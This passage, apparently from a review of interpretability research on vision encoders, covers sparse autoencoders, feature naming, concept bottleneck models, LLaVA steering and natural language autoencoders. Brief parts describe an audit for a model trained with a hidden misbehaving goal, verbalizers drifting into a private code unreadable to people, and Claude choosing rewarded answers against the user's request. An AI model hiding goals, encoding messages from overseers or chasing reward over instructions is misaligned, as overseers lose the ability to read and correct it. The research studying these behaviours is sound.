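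Nested dictionaries make naming harder, however, because a later feature's atom may represent only the detail it adds. Suppose the "dog" atom is (1, 0) and its child's atom, which represents the coat and markings that distinguish huskies, is (0, 1). Suppose also that the word "husky" has the embedding (0.71, 0.71) and "fur" has (0.2, 0.98). The child's atom has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with "fur" and 0.71 with "husky", so the nearest-word method names it "fur". Insight adds the parent's atom before matching, which gives (1, 1). This vector has a similarity of 1 with "husky" and 0.83 with "fur", so Insight names the feature "husky". Insight also uses a much larger vocabulary than DN-CBM, which includes multi-word phrases.

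Wittenmayer and colleagues tested location by comparing each feature's active area with outlines people had drawn around objects and their parts. They divided the area of overlap by the total area the two cover, and used the best-matching outline for each feature. On a dataset of object parts, Insight averaged 44.3%, Lim and colleagues' patch SAE 32.2% and DN-CBM 18.7%, though DN-CBM needed a separate method to produce its heat maps.

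Crowdworkers also rated 1,000 features, with five people rating each. They rated consistency 4 or 5 out of 5 in more than half of the cases, and their ratings of the relations were similar. The evidence for the names is weaker. People's own descriptions of a feature were closer to Insight's name for it than to a random name, but a vague or partly wrong name could also pass that test.

For classification, Insight pools each feature's values over the patches and trains a linear classifier on the result. With ViT-B/16, it was 78.9% accurate on ImageNet and 55.4% on Places365, almost the same as DN-CBM, which reached 79.5% on ImageNet. The most accurate earlier bottleneck model with fully localised concepts, SALF-CBM, reached 76.3% and 49.4%. Neither Insight nor DN-CBM limited the number of contributing concepts in these results. Localised features therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when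 the classifier can use all of them.

Insight can also divide an image into labelled regions. A user supplies a list of words, and Insight labels each patch with the word whose embedding is closest to the patch's rebuilt embedding. The scores below are the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent. The paper lists two sets of results for Insight.

| Method | VOC | COCO-Stuff | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
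|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-DINOiser | 62.2 | 24.6 | 31.1 | 20.1 |
| Insight, higher results | 61.6 | 24.0 | 31.5 | 20.4 |
| Insight, lower results | 59.0 | 22.6 | 27.8 | 18.2 |

In the higher set, replacing the embeddings with sparse codes makes almost no difference. Because a rebuilt patch is a sum of atoms, its similarity to a word splits into one contribution per feature. In a beach scene, "sport kite" contributed 32.0% to the region labelled as a kite, "kite string" 26.9% and "sail boats" 5.0%. Anyone who doubts the label can see which features produced it, provided the features are named correctly.

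### How names go wrong

The nearest-word method always returns a word, even when the vocabulary doesn't contain a good one. Rao and colleagues found two features named "bridges", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature got the right name. When they instead removed "bridges" from the vocabulary, the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities known for an arch bridge and a suspension bridge respectively. A reader who saw "lisbon" in an explanation would probably conclude that the classifier had recognised a place.

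The original name, "bridges", was accurate but too broad, which made the problem harder to notice. Broad names measurably harm M-CBM, which merges features with nearly identical labels into one concept. De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, which wrote more generic labels and marked images less accurately. The number of ImageNet concepts fell from 2,648 to 1,768, and accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. These results don't separate the effect of generic labels from that of inaccurate marking, but they show how much M-CBM depends on the model that writes and applies the labels. Broad labels can also make explanations less informative for users. In PCBM-ReD's explanations for skin lesions, "Mix of brown, black, gray colors" was the top concept for both a basal cell carcinoma, which is a cancer, and an ordinary mole.

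Other errors come from what the top images happen to share, such as a dog in every picture that strongly activates a snow feature. M-CBM guards against this by including inactive images that closely resemble the activating ones. If a picture of a dog on grass leaves the feature at zero, that is evidence against the name "dog", whereas a random inactive picture of a teapot is consistent with both "dog" and "snow". PCBM-ReD lacks this check because it gives its language model only descriptions of the top images. It also can't name a feature after a property that the descriptions leave out. One of its top concepts for a Tibetan terrier was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

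Highlighting the active region also helps, but it can introduce errors. In M-CBM, GPT-4.1 gave some features for moles labels about skin tone, apparently because it treated the highlighting on the surrounding skin as a property of the skin.

A name can also fit the images that activate a feature most strongly but not those that activate it more weakly. Rao and colleagues' "plane" feature was active on a picture of an airport terminal, probably because CLIP had learned to associate the two. In Insight's beach scene, a feature named "sandy desert" contributed almost half of the evidence for one region. The feature may well respond to sand in general, in which case the segmentation is correct and only the name is misleading.

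PCBM-ReD's filter creates a subtler risk. Gong and colleagues instruct its language model to give low scores to phrases about the background, which they regard as shortcuts. If the encoder has a strong feature for bamboo behind landbirds, the filter removes "bamboo" from the vocabulary, but the information stays in the embedding, and 650 other phrases can rebuild most of it. The explanation would then list only sensible properties of birds while the classifier still relied on the bamboo. DN-CBM left "forest" and "beach" on its list, which made the explanation look worse but allowed Rao and colleagues to fix the classifier.

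### Comparing discovered and chosen concepts

If people have already chosen a list of concepts, one can check how much of it the discovered features cover. Rao and colleagues did this with 102 attributes that people had labelled in photographs of scenes. They used the attributes as the vocabulary for naming, merged features that got the same name, and dropped those whose atoms matched their names poorly. For each image, they divided the number of attributes on both the predicted and the true list by the number on at least one of them. If the prediction is snow, trees and cold, and the true list is snow, trees and hiking, the score is 2/4, or 50%.

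The SAE features scored 18.3% on average, while comparing CLIP's image embeddings directly with the attributes' text embeddings scored 22.0%. So when the attributes to look for are already known, using SAE features makes CLIP slightly worse at finding them. The advantage of an SAE is that it can find concepts nobody thought to list.

Names can hide a mismatch, so it also helps to compare concepts geometrically. A bottleneck model's concept layer has a direction for each chosen concept, and an SAE's atoms are also directions. The atoms' concept cone is the set of all their weighted sums with non-negative weights. To test how well the cone covers a chosen concept, one finds the point in the cone closest to the concept's direction and measures what remains. With the atoms dog (1, 0) and snow (0, 1), a concept at (0.6, 0.8) lies inside the cone, so nothing remains. For a concept at (−0.6, 0.8),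 the closest point is 0.8 times snow, which leaves 36% of the concept's squared length.

A large dictionary can pass this test too easily. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the cone of randomly chosen atoms almost certainly fills the whole space once there are clearly more than twice as many atoms as dimensions, and DN-CBM's SAE has eight times as many. Every direction then counts as covered, including meaningless ones. The measure is informative only if it limits how many atoms can be combined to match a chosen concept. If one or two atoms nearly match the concept, the SAE has found it on its own, but a match that takes 300 atoms doesn't show this.

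## Giving visual concepts to a language model

To answer questions about a photograph, a language model can receive the photograph's content as words in the prompt or as vectors from a vision encoder. With vectors, researchers can change a single feature and observe how the answer changes. In a 2026 method, a language model instead describes a vector in whole sentences, which replace the sparse code.

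### Classifying from a caption

A language bottleneck turns an image into text, and a language model classifies the image from the text alone. As in a concept bottleneck model, a person can read everything the prediction depends on, but nobody has to list the concepts in advance. *Reading Is Believing* (Udo and Koshinaka, 2024) tested this on photographs of natural disasters from social media. One task was to identify the type of disaster from seven options, including "not disaster", and the other was to grade the damage on three levels. Existing captioning models described each photograph in text, and BERT, a small language model trained on these descriptions, predicted the answer.

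| Classifier | Disaster type | Damage severity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from the image | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| ViT-Base, from the image | 84.2% | 79.0% |
| BERT, from captions by a small early captioner | 42.4% | 55.1% |
| BERT, from captions by BLIP | 70.6% | 72.5% |
| BERT, from captions by BLIP-2 | 78.1% | 76.8% |
| BERT, from text by CLIP Interrogator | 85.1% | 79.9% |

Accuracy depends heavily on the caption. For one test photograph of high waves in a storm, the right answer is "hurricane". BLIP's caption mentioned an oil rig on a foggy day, and BERT answered "not disaster". BLIP-2's caption mentioned a large wave, and BERT answered correctly. The captioner isn't given the question, and BERT can't recover anything the caption omits.

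CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes prompts for image generators, was the only source of text that beat the image classifiers on both tasks. Udo and Koshinaka infer from its code that it starts with a BLIP caption, then adds phrases from a list of about 100,000 that CLIP matches to the image. The result is close to a SpLiCE list without the weights. For the storm photograph, it added more than a dozen phrases, including "rough seas" and "towering waves". For other photographs, it often added irrelevant ones, such as "movie poster". Udo and Koshinaka note that this text is not meant for people to read, so their best result only weakly supports the idea that a readable description is enough.

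The advantage over ViT-Base on disaster types is also small, about 28 of the 3,213 test photographs. It may come from CLIP's much larger training set rather than from the use of words. The experiment doesn't include a classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings, which would help separate the two explanations. BERT can also learn from phrases that don't describe the photograph accurately. If "youtube video screenshot" turns up more often for floods than for earthquakes, it helps BERT tell them apart, much as random words can help a bottleneck model.

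### What a description leaves out

To measure how much an image loses when it passes through words, Kodathala and Vunnam (2025), in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, turned descriptions back into images. They took 150 prompts from a public collection, and one of Google's Gemini models generated a picture from each. A second Gemini model described the picture, and the first one generated a new picture from the description. By a learned measure of perceptual difference, 99.3% of the new pictures were substantially degraded. By a measure that compares local structure at matching positions, 91.5% were. (No whole number of pictures out of 150 gives 91.5%, so Kodathala and Vunnam may have left out a few pairs.)

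These percentages probably overstate how much is lost in the words. An image generator produces a different picture each time, even from the same prompt, and the four steps don't include a second picture from the original prompt to measure this difference. Comparing positions also penalises a picture when a figure has moved slightly to the left, even though every concept is still there.

In one of their examples, the prompt was for a Mediterranean shrine, painted digitally in the style of four named artists. The description has more than 300 words and includes the bull horns above the entrance, the pottery on the altar and a distant sailboat. It leaves out the artists and even the fact that the picture is a painting. A long description can therefore omit a property of the whole image, such as its style, which had separate features in DINOv2's dictionary.

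*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, uses a comparison that suits concepts better. Gemini 3.0 Pro describes a photograph in enough detail to recreate it, and an image generator draws a new picture from the description. The study then compares the two pictures' embeddings in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Small shifts in position affect these embeddings less than they affect the pixels. But if DINOv3 discards a detail, the test can't detect that the description left it out.

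### From patches to words

Multimodal models such as LLaVA give the language model vectors computed from the image instead of a caption. In LLaVA, CLIP's encoder computes an embedding for each patch of the image, and a small added network converts these embeddings into vectors of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model processes these vectors, called visual tokens, together with the words of the prompt. This keeps information that a caption would lose, but a person can't read the visual tokens.

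Visual tokens seem to contain information that corresponds to words. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) finds that the parts of multimodal models that read printed text in images can also turn visual tokens into words where the image contains no text, even at the language model's input.

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* reads one property of an object at a time by asking a question, such as which word best describes its colour. For a few example images, the method calculates how a small change in the object's visual tokens would change the vector from which the language model chooses its answer. The average of these calculations is a matrix J, which gives every word t in the vocabulary a score:

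score of word t = w_t · J(v − v₀)

Here v is the average of the object's visual tokens, v₀ is the same average over the example images, and w_t is the vector the model uses for word t when predicting the next word. Since J depends on the question, the same taxi can get "yellow" for a question about its colour and "metallic" for one about its material. Comparing visual tokens directly with word embeddings mostly returns the name of the object.

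With 16 examples, the method picked the right colour out of four in 72.5% of cases, compared with 55.0% for a linear classifier trained on labels. For colours that didn't appear in the examples, its accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 72.1% for the full model. The linear approximation therefore captures much, but not all, of how the model answers the question. It also identifies only the property asked about, so finding out what else the visual tokens contain requires another question or a sparse code.

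### Changing one feature in LLaVA

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues tested whether changing a CLIP feature changes LLaVA's answers as expected from the images that activate the feature most. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on patch embeddings from near the end of CLIP's encoder and inserted it between the encoder and the language model. To steer LLaVA, they set one feature to a fixed value on every patch, rebuilt the embeddings from the changed codes and passed them to the language model. They did not change LLaVA's weights.

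They first gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. The unsteered poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. As they raised a feature whose top images show pencils, the poem began to include pencils' attributes, and at high values it was only about pencils. Negative values suppressed a concept. LLaVA normally described one photograph as a cutting board with knives and strawberries. As they lowered the knife feature, it first called the knives wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still mentioned the board and strawberries.

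To measure the effect across many features, they asked LLaVA to name the content of an image in exactly one word while they held one feature at 100. They then used CLIP to compare this word with the 16 images that activate the feature most strongly. With the white image and 1,000 different features, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. With 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten features, it raised the average from 0.211 to 0.263. By comparison, ImageNet images had an average similarity of 0.185 to a random class name and 0.283 to the correct one, so the increases from steering were about half the size of this gap. The paper reports an improvement of about 22%, which is the relative increase from 0.212 to 0.259.

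Many of the directions that the SAE found in CLIP therefore affect the language model roughly as their top images suggest. It is less clear whether the features have the same effect at ordinary strengths, since no real photograph has a pencil on every patch. Also, unlike Stevens and colleagues, Pach and colleagues passed on the rebuilt embeddings without adding back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so the steered answers may partly reflect the SAE's errors.

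Lanza and colleagues studied an SAE inside the language model of LLaVA-NeXT, at a layer where image and text information has had a chance to mix. For each of the SAE's first 5,000 features, they asked a larger multimodal model to propose one concept from the images that most activated the feature and another from the texts that did. They counted a feature as multimodal if the model produced both concepts and the two were similar enough.

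This gave 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones, leaving more than 2,000 without a usable proposal. The multimodal count uses a similarity threshold of 0.8. It would be 223 at 0.7 and 23 at 0.9, so these figures reflect the naming procedure as well as the model.

They also steered one feature of each type while the model told a story about a person, using a value nearly 20 times the average activation. The story changed more when the prompt included an image, and the multimodal feature seemed to have the strongest effect. This test covered only three features, so it doesn't show how features behave in general.

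### Turning a changed feature back into a picture

When researchers steer LLaVA, the effect appears only in its words, so a change that the model doesn't mention goes unnoticed. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turn the changed embeddings back into a picture instead. They select the patches where a feature is most active and multiply its value there by a factor γ. For a patch embedding h, the feature's value z_k and its atom d_k, the new embedding is

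h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k d_k

Setting γ = 1 changes nothing, γ = 0 removes the feature's contribution, and γ = 3 triples it. As in Stevens and colleagues' interventions, the SAE's reconstruction error does not affect the result. The changed embeddings pass through the encoder's last layer, and a separate network then reconstructs an image from the resulting patch embeddings.

The images that most strongly activated one feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature could instead have been responding to the position of the tail or to birds in flight. When Gu and colleagues raised the feature's value, the tail in the picture turned whiter, which supports the interpretation that it represents pale tail feathers.

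To test how useful such pictures are, they gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a multimodal model, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new photographs activates that feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. The photographs in each pair had similar embeddings but very different values for the feature. The table shows the accuracy for features learned on DINOv3.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
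|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and changed pictures | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The model did worse with the descriptions than with the top images, even though it had written the descriptions from those images itself. The gap is small on ImageNet and larger for birds and cars, where features often represent details that are hard to name. A short description of a feature therefore loses information even when the same model writes and reads it.

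The changed pictures helped less than ordinary photographs with low activation did. On birds, adding those photographs to the top images raised accuracy by 6.7 points, while adding the changed pictures instead raised it by 1.9. When Gu and colleagues added the changed pictures to both the top images and the low-activation photographs, accuracy improved in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder.

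The pictures can also misrepresent a feature. The measured value of single-patch features moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. For features of the summary embedding, which Gu and colleagues changed indirectly through a combination of patch features, it did so in 87.0% of cases. When a feature doesn't respond as intended, the change in the picture is poor evidence of what the feature represents.

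### Sentences in place of a sparse code

All of these features still need names or example images. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this step by using ordinary sentences as the code in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They work at Anthropic and developed the method on its language model, Claude. The evidence so far comes from text-based language models, not from image encoders.

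A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation at the place in its input where a word's embedding would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs about the activation.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads this text and computes a vector from it.
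3. Training reduces the squared difference between this vector and the original activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original.

The text thus replaces the sparse code, and the reconstructor replaces the dictionary. But nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or true. To start with readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude and penalised the verbalizer for moving far from that style. The text explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this preparation, and 60–80% after full training.

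The descriptions have led researchers to discoveries they could check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

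SpLiCE's sparse code describes an image in 10 to 30 words, while an NLA writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a single activation. At that rate, describing each of a photograph's 196 patches would take 98,000 tokens. But an NLA's sentences can express relations that a list of words can't, such as the knife going into the orange in SpLiCE's example.

A sparse code is also easier to check. Its features' contributions add up to the rebuilt embedding, so anyone can calculate how much each feature adds and how much is missing. The same feature also recurs in thousands of images, which may reveal a wrong name. An NLA writes new text each time, and nobody can trace a statement back to a particular part of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single statements and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true statements did more damage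 than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge any one statement.

The verbalizer often produces false statements. In one case, its text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not occur in the passage the model was processing. Statements about the general theme were true more often than those about specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. The share of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions improved. An SAE's names can be wrong too, but its encoder is only a linear layer with a cut-off, whereas the verbalizer is a complete language model and can generate plausible details that the activation doesn't contain.

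Despite these errors, free text can be more useful than sparse features for forming hypotheses. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports a test in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden goal of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to that model's training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3% with other tools, including an SAE.

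### When the words work as a code

A text can help one model rebuild another's activations even if it doesn't mean what a person would take it to mean. In early experiments without the preparation on summaries, the reconstruction kept improving while some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text, a code that only the reconstructor could use.

Readable text can also serve as a code. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a version of these autoencoders that receives the activations at 12 consecutive tokens and has to reconstruct the last activation. On average, its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, without a description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full system. Copying alone could therefore account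 for most of the full system's score, though the copied words don't show how the model has processed them. The paper doesn't treat this as a major problem at present, because the descriptions did about as well as or better than the standard version's on tests of their content.

One way to detect a hidden code is to change the wording but keep the meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the information isn't in the exact choice or order of words, but the descriptions could still be false. For example, Rao and colleagues' naming method once gave the name "lisbon" to a feature for suspension bridges. A reconstructor could learn to turn "Lisbon" into the direction for suspension bridges, and it might do the same with "the capital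 of Portugal", in which case the description would pass the paraphrase test but still mislead a person.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in general terms in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text may still explain wrongly what the activation does. They consider interventions a better test because these can show that an explanation is wrong.

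Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did carry out interventions. In one, Claude was completing a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to Claude's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. The edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, so they also tried a less direct one. A user asked for an odd number, but according to the instructions even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often.

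The second experiment is stronger because the edit didn't contain the answer. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like an extra instruction in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not whether it represents a belief about the reward, the wording of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers. Similarly, LLaVA's pencil poem shows that the feature can make the model write about pencils, but not that the feature means "pencil" whenever it is active.

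A person could check a description of an image embedding against the image, but the description may match the image without matching the embedding. Suppose an embedding contains only "dog" and "snow". A verbalizer might add a sledge because dogs, snow and sledges often appeared together in its training data. If the photograph does show one, anyone who checked the description against the photograph would wrongly conclude that the encoder had detected the sledge.

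## Testing features against human concepts

The images that activate a feature most strongly don't show how many other images with the same concept it misses, or which of their shared properties it responds to. Labelled photographs can be used to count the misses, and pairs of photographs that differ in only one property can be used to identify the property. Klotz and colleagues used both to test SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2. Chiaburu and colleagues instead had a language model explain a feature in words, then checked whether the explanation could be used to predict where the feature is active.

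### Matching features to annotations

Klotz and colleagues start from photographs in which people have recorded what is present. They use the bird dataset CUB, with its full list of 312 attributes, and MSCOCO, with 80 kinds of object. They count a feature as active on an image if its value is above zero, and compare this yes or no with the annotation. Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the feature's active images that have the attribute) with recall (the share of images with the attribute on which the feature is active):

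F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an attribute is present in images 1 to 4 of a set of 8. Feature A is active on images 1 and 2, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Feature B is active on images 3, 4 and 5, so its F1 is 0.57. Neither feature matches the attribute well alone, but "A or B" is active on images 1 to 5, with a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. The SAE may have split one concept between the two features.

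To find such groups, Klotz and colleagues devised Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), which adapts the greedy search of matching pursuit to yes-or-no data. In the example, it works like this:

1. The target is the set of images with the attribute, 1 to 4. FBMP selects the feature that matches the target best, which is A.
2. It removes A's images from the target, which leaves 3 and 4.
3. It selects the feature that best matches the remaining target. This is B, which covers both images and adds one false alarm.
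4. It compares "A or B" with the full annotation. F1 has risen from 0.67 to 0.89, so B stays in the group.

The search stops when another feature would no longer raise F1, or when the group reaches a size limit, normally three.

For the selections in steps 1 and 3, Klotz and colleagues recommend F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight, because later features can fill in missed images but can't remove a false alarm. Suppose a third feature, C, is active on images 1 to 4 and on 6 and 7. C has the highest F1, 0.8, so a search by F1 would select it first, have no target left, and stop at 0.8. By F0.5, A scores 0.83 and C only 0.71, so the search selects A, then B, and reaches an F1 of 0.89.

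Taking the features with the best individual scores works much worse than FBMP, because those features tend to repeat one another and their false alarms add up. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 features on MSCOCO, groups of ten chosen this way scored 0.16 after a correction for chance, compared with 0.40 for FBMP with the same size limit.

The "or" in step 4 limits what FBMP can repair. It correctly reunites koalas in close-up with koalas in trees, but a split "striped belly" would need an "and", because "stripes or belly" is active on far too many birds. (The formula that the paper prints for the final score does use "and", but the algorithm uses "or". With "and", the group of A and B would score zero.)

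### How much of a match is chance

A feature that is active on all eight images has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, the same as A's. An F1 score therefore means little without a baseline. A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a feature that fits an attribute by chance.

Klotz and colleagues correct for this by repeating the search on an untrained SAE of the same size, with random weights, and subtracting its score from the trained SAE's. If the trained SAE scores 0.50 and the untrained one 0.15 (invented figures), the adjusted score is 0.35. With both encoders and both datasets, the untrained SAE's score rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, so larger dictionaries would look better than they are without the subtraction.

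An untrained SAE is also useful for testing the metrics themselves, since a good metric should give trained SAEs much better scores. The matching score did this, but the MonoSemanticity score, averaged over all features, hardly differed between trained SAEs, an untrained one and random activations. Pach and colleagues designed the MonoSemanticity score for single features, so this result is evidence against using its average to rank SAEs, but not against every use of it. A third metric, which measures whether neighbouring images in the original embeddings are still neighbours in the sparse codes, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

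Even the best SAEs matched the annotations much less closely than linear classifiers trained on labeled embeddings. The embeddings contain more information about these attributes than a few features can recover.

Some apparent errors come from the labels. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most strongly activated the matched features showed birds with orange underparts, so the features responded to the colour but not the body part. Other errors are real, as with a feature matched to "sports ball" whose four top images were all about tennis, including one with no visible ball. Such a feature can match the labels fairly well because tennis photographs often contain balls. Testing whether it responds to the ball or the game requires the same tennis photograph with and without the ball.

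### Changing one thing in a photograph

Klotz and colleagues made such pairs with Flux2, a model that generates and edits images. For synCUB, Flux2 receives a photograph of a bird and another that shows the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast. It changes the first bird's breast from solid to spotted and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. For synCOCO, it removes every object of one kind, such as umbrellas, from an everyday scene. Klotz and colleagues didn't add objects, because the results would often be implausible, such as a car where a table had been.

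| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects changed | 43 | 79 |

People checked every pair in the final synCOCO. In synCUB they checked only the pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. When they later checked a sample of the unflagged pairs, they rejected about one in ten, so some faulty edits remain in synCUB.

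The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched features respond to the edit. A group of features counts as on if any of its members is active. For each pair of images, the group matched to the added attribute gets +1 if it turns on, −1 if it turns off and 0 if it doesn't change. The group matched to the removed attribute gets a value in the same way. Then:

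TAPAScore = average for added attributes − average for removed attributes

Suppose ten birds change from a solid to a spotted breast. The "spotted" group turns on for six of them and off for one, an average change of 0.5. The "solid" group turns off for four and on for one, an average change of −0.3. The TAPAScore is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, out of a possible 2. In synCOCO nothing is added, so the maximum score is 1.

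Only switching on or off counts, so a feature that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 contributes nothing. And if one feature in the "spotted" group is wrongly active on the solid breast, the group is already on, so it can't turn on when another feature correctly detects the spots.

TAPAScore passed the test with the untrained SAE more clearly than any other metric, falling to nearly zero. Klotz and colleagues also examined the groups matched to attributes that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged. These groups changed in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider these rates low, but 21% is high for unintended changes. Such changes don't necessarily inflate TAPAScore, since those in random directions cancel out in the score.

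### What larger dictionaries gain and lose

Klotz and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE at sizes from 128 to 4,096 features, using one embedding per image. All except JumpReLU used 32 active features. On MSCOCO with CLIP, the adjusted matching score rose with dictionary size for all four and mostly levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. The table compares this with the other results for CLIP.

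| SAE | Size with the best match on birds | Response to edits on birds | Response to edits on MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls beyond about 1,024 |
| BatchTopK | 512 | Rises and falls with the match | Falls beyond about 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Rises and falls with the match | Best at 2,048 |

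A larger dictionary can match the annotations better but respond less well when the attribute changes. With CLIP, this happened for the TopK SAE on the birds and for every kind of SAE except Matryoshka on MSCOCO. The effect was weaker with DINOv2. The TopK SAE's response on the birds peaked at 256 to 512 features and then fell less steeply than with CLIP, while the Matryoshka SAE responded best at the largest sizes.

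The paper doesn't establish why. A larger dictionary may have room for narrow features that respond to typical scenes, such as a tennis match, and these can match the label "sports ball" without responding to the ball itself. A good match with labels doesn't guarantee a good response. Across all the SAEs, the match and response scores rose together on the birds. On MSCOCO, they were almost unrelated when FBMP chose the features, and when each attribute had only one feature, the SAEs with better matches tended to respond less well.

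Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the best size probably depends on the training data. The bird dataset CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs, so a dictionary of 4,096 features has fewer than three photographs per feature. On CUB, the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed test images less well as their dictionaries grew, which is a sign of overfitting. Rao and colleagues trained 8,192 features on a much larger collection, where that number may not be excessive. But this kind of overfitting doesn't explain the MSCOCO results, because reconstruction there kept improving with size.

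The number of active features matters too. In a TopK SAE with 1,024 features, the match on birds was best with 16 or 32 active features, and the response on MSCOCO was best with 32. Both matching scores dropped sharply with more active features.

### Explaining a feature, then predicting it

Annotations can only test features against concepts that somebody has labelled. Automated interpretability scoring avoids this limit. Bills and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for neurons in language models. One language model reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes an explanation of what activates it. A second model uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

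Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the method to images:

1. They train an SAE on patch embeddings and find the ten images on which a feature is most active.
2. They divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 squares, and the multimodal model LLaVA describes the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. The language model Gemma reads the captions from five of the images together with the feature's activation in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a one-sentence explanation.
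4. Gemma then reads the captions from the other five images and from five random ones, without the activations. It uses the explanation to predict the activation in each of these 160 squares.
5. The correlation between Gemma's predictions and the real activations is the feature's score.

One feature learned on bird photographs responds to green vegetation, according to Gemma's explanation, and the correlation between Gemma's predictions and the real values was 0.76. Gemma predicted 9 for several squares where the real value was 5, but overestimating every value by the same factor doesn't affect a correlation.

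When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions provide useful information. But they also miss some visual details. If LLaVA leaves out a faint pattern of stripes, a feature that responds to the stripes gets a low score, even though a person might recognise the pattern at once.

To compare the score with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people, 16 of whom gave usable answers. The participants did both of Gemma's tasks, but with images instead of captions and with three levels of activation. They did this for two features, one for tree branches and one for water, with ten images per feature in the prediction task. The feature was inactive everywhere on six of the twenty images, which leaves a correlation undefined. Across the other 14, the correlation between Gemma's score and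 the participants' average was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be anywhere from weak to strong.

Each data point in the study is an image, so the correlation shows that Gemma and people tend to find the same images difficult. It doesn't show that features with higher scores are easier for people to understand, which is what matters for choosing an SAE. Testing that would take many features, including some that make no sense to anyone. This study had two, and most participants recognised each one. Part of the correlation may come from the difference between the two features, since Gemma and the participants both scored higher on water than on branches. Gemma scored 0.88 and 0.66, and the participants averaged 0.63 and 0.51.

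### Sparse autoencoders that are hardly sparse

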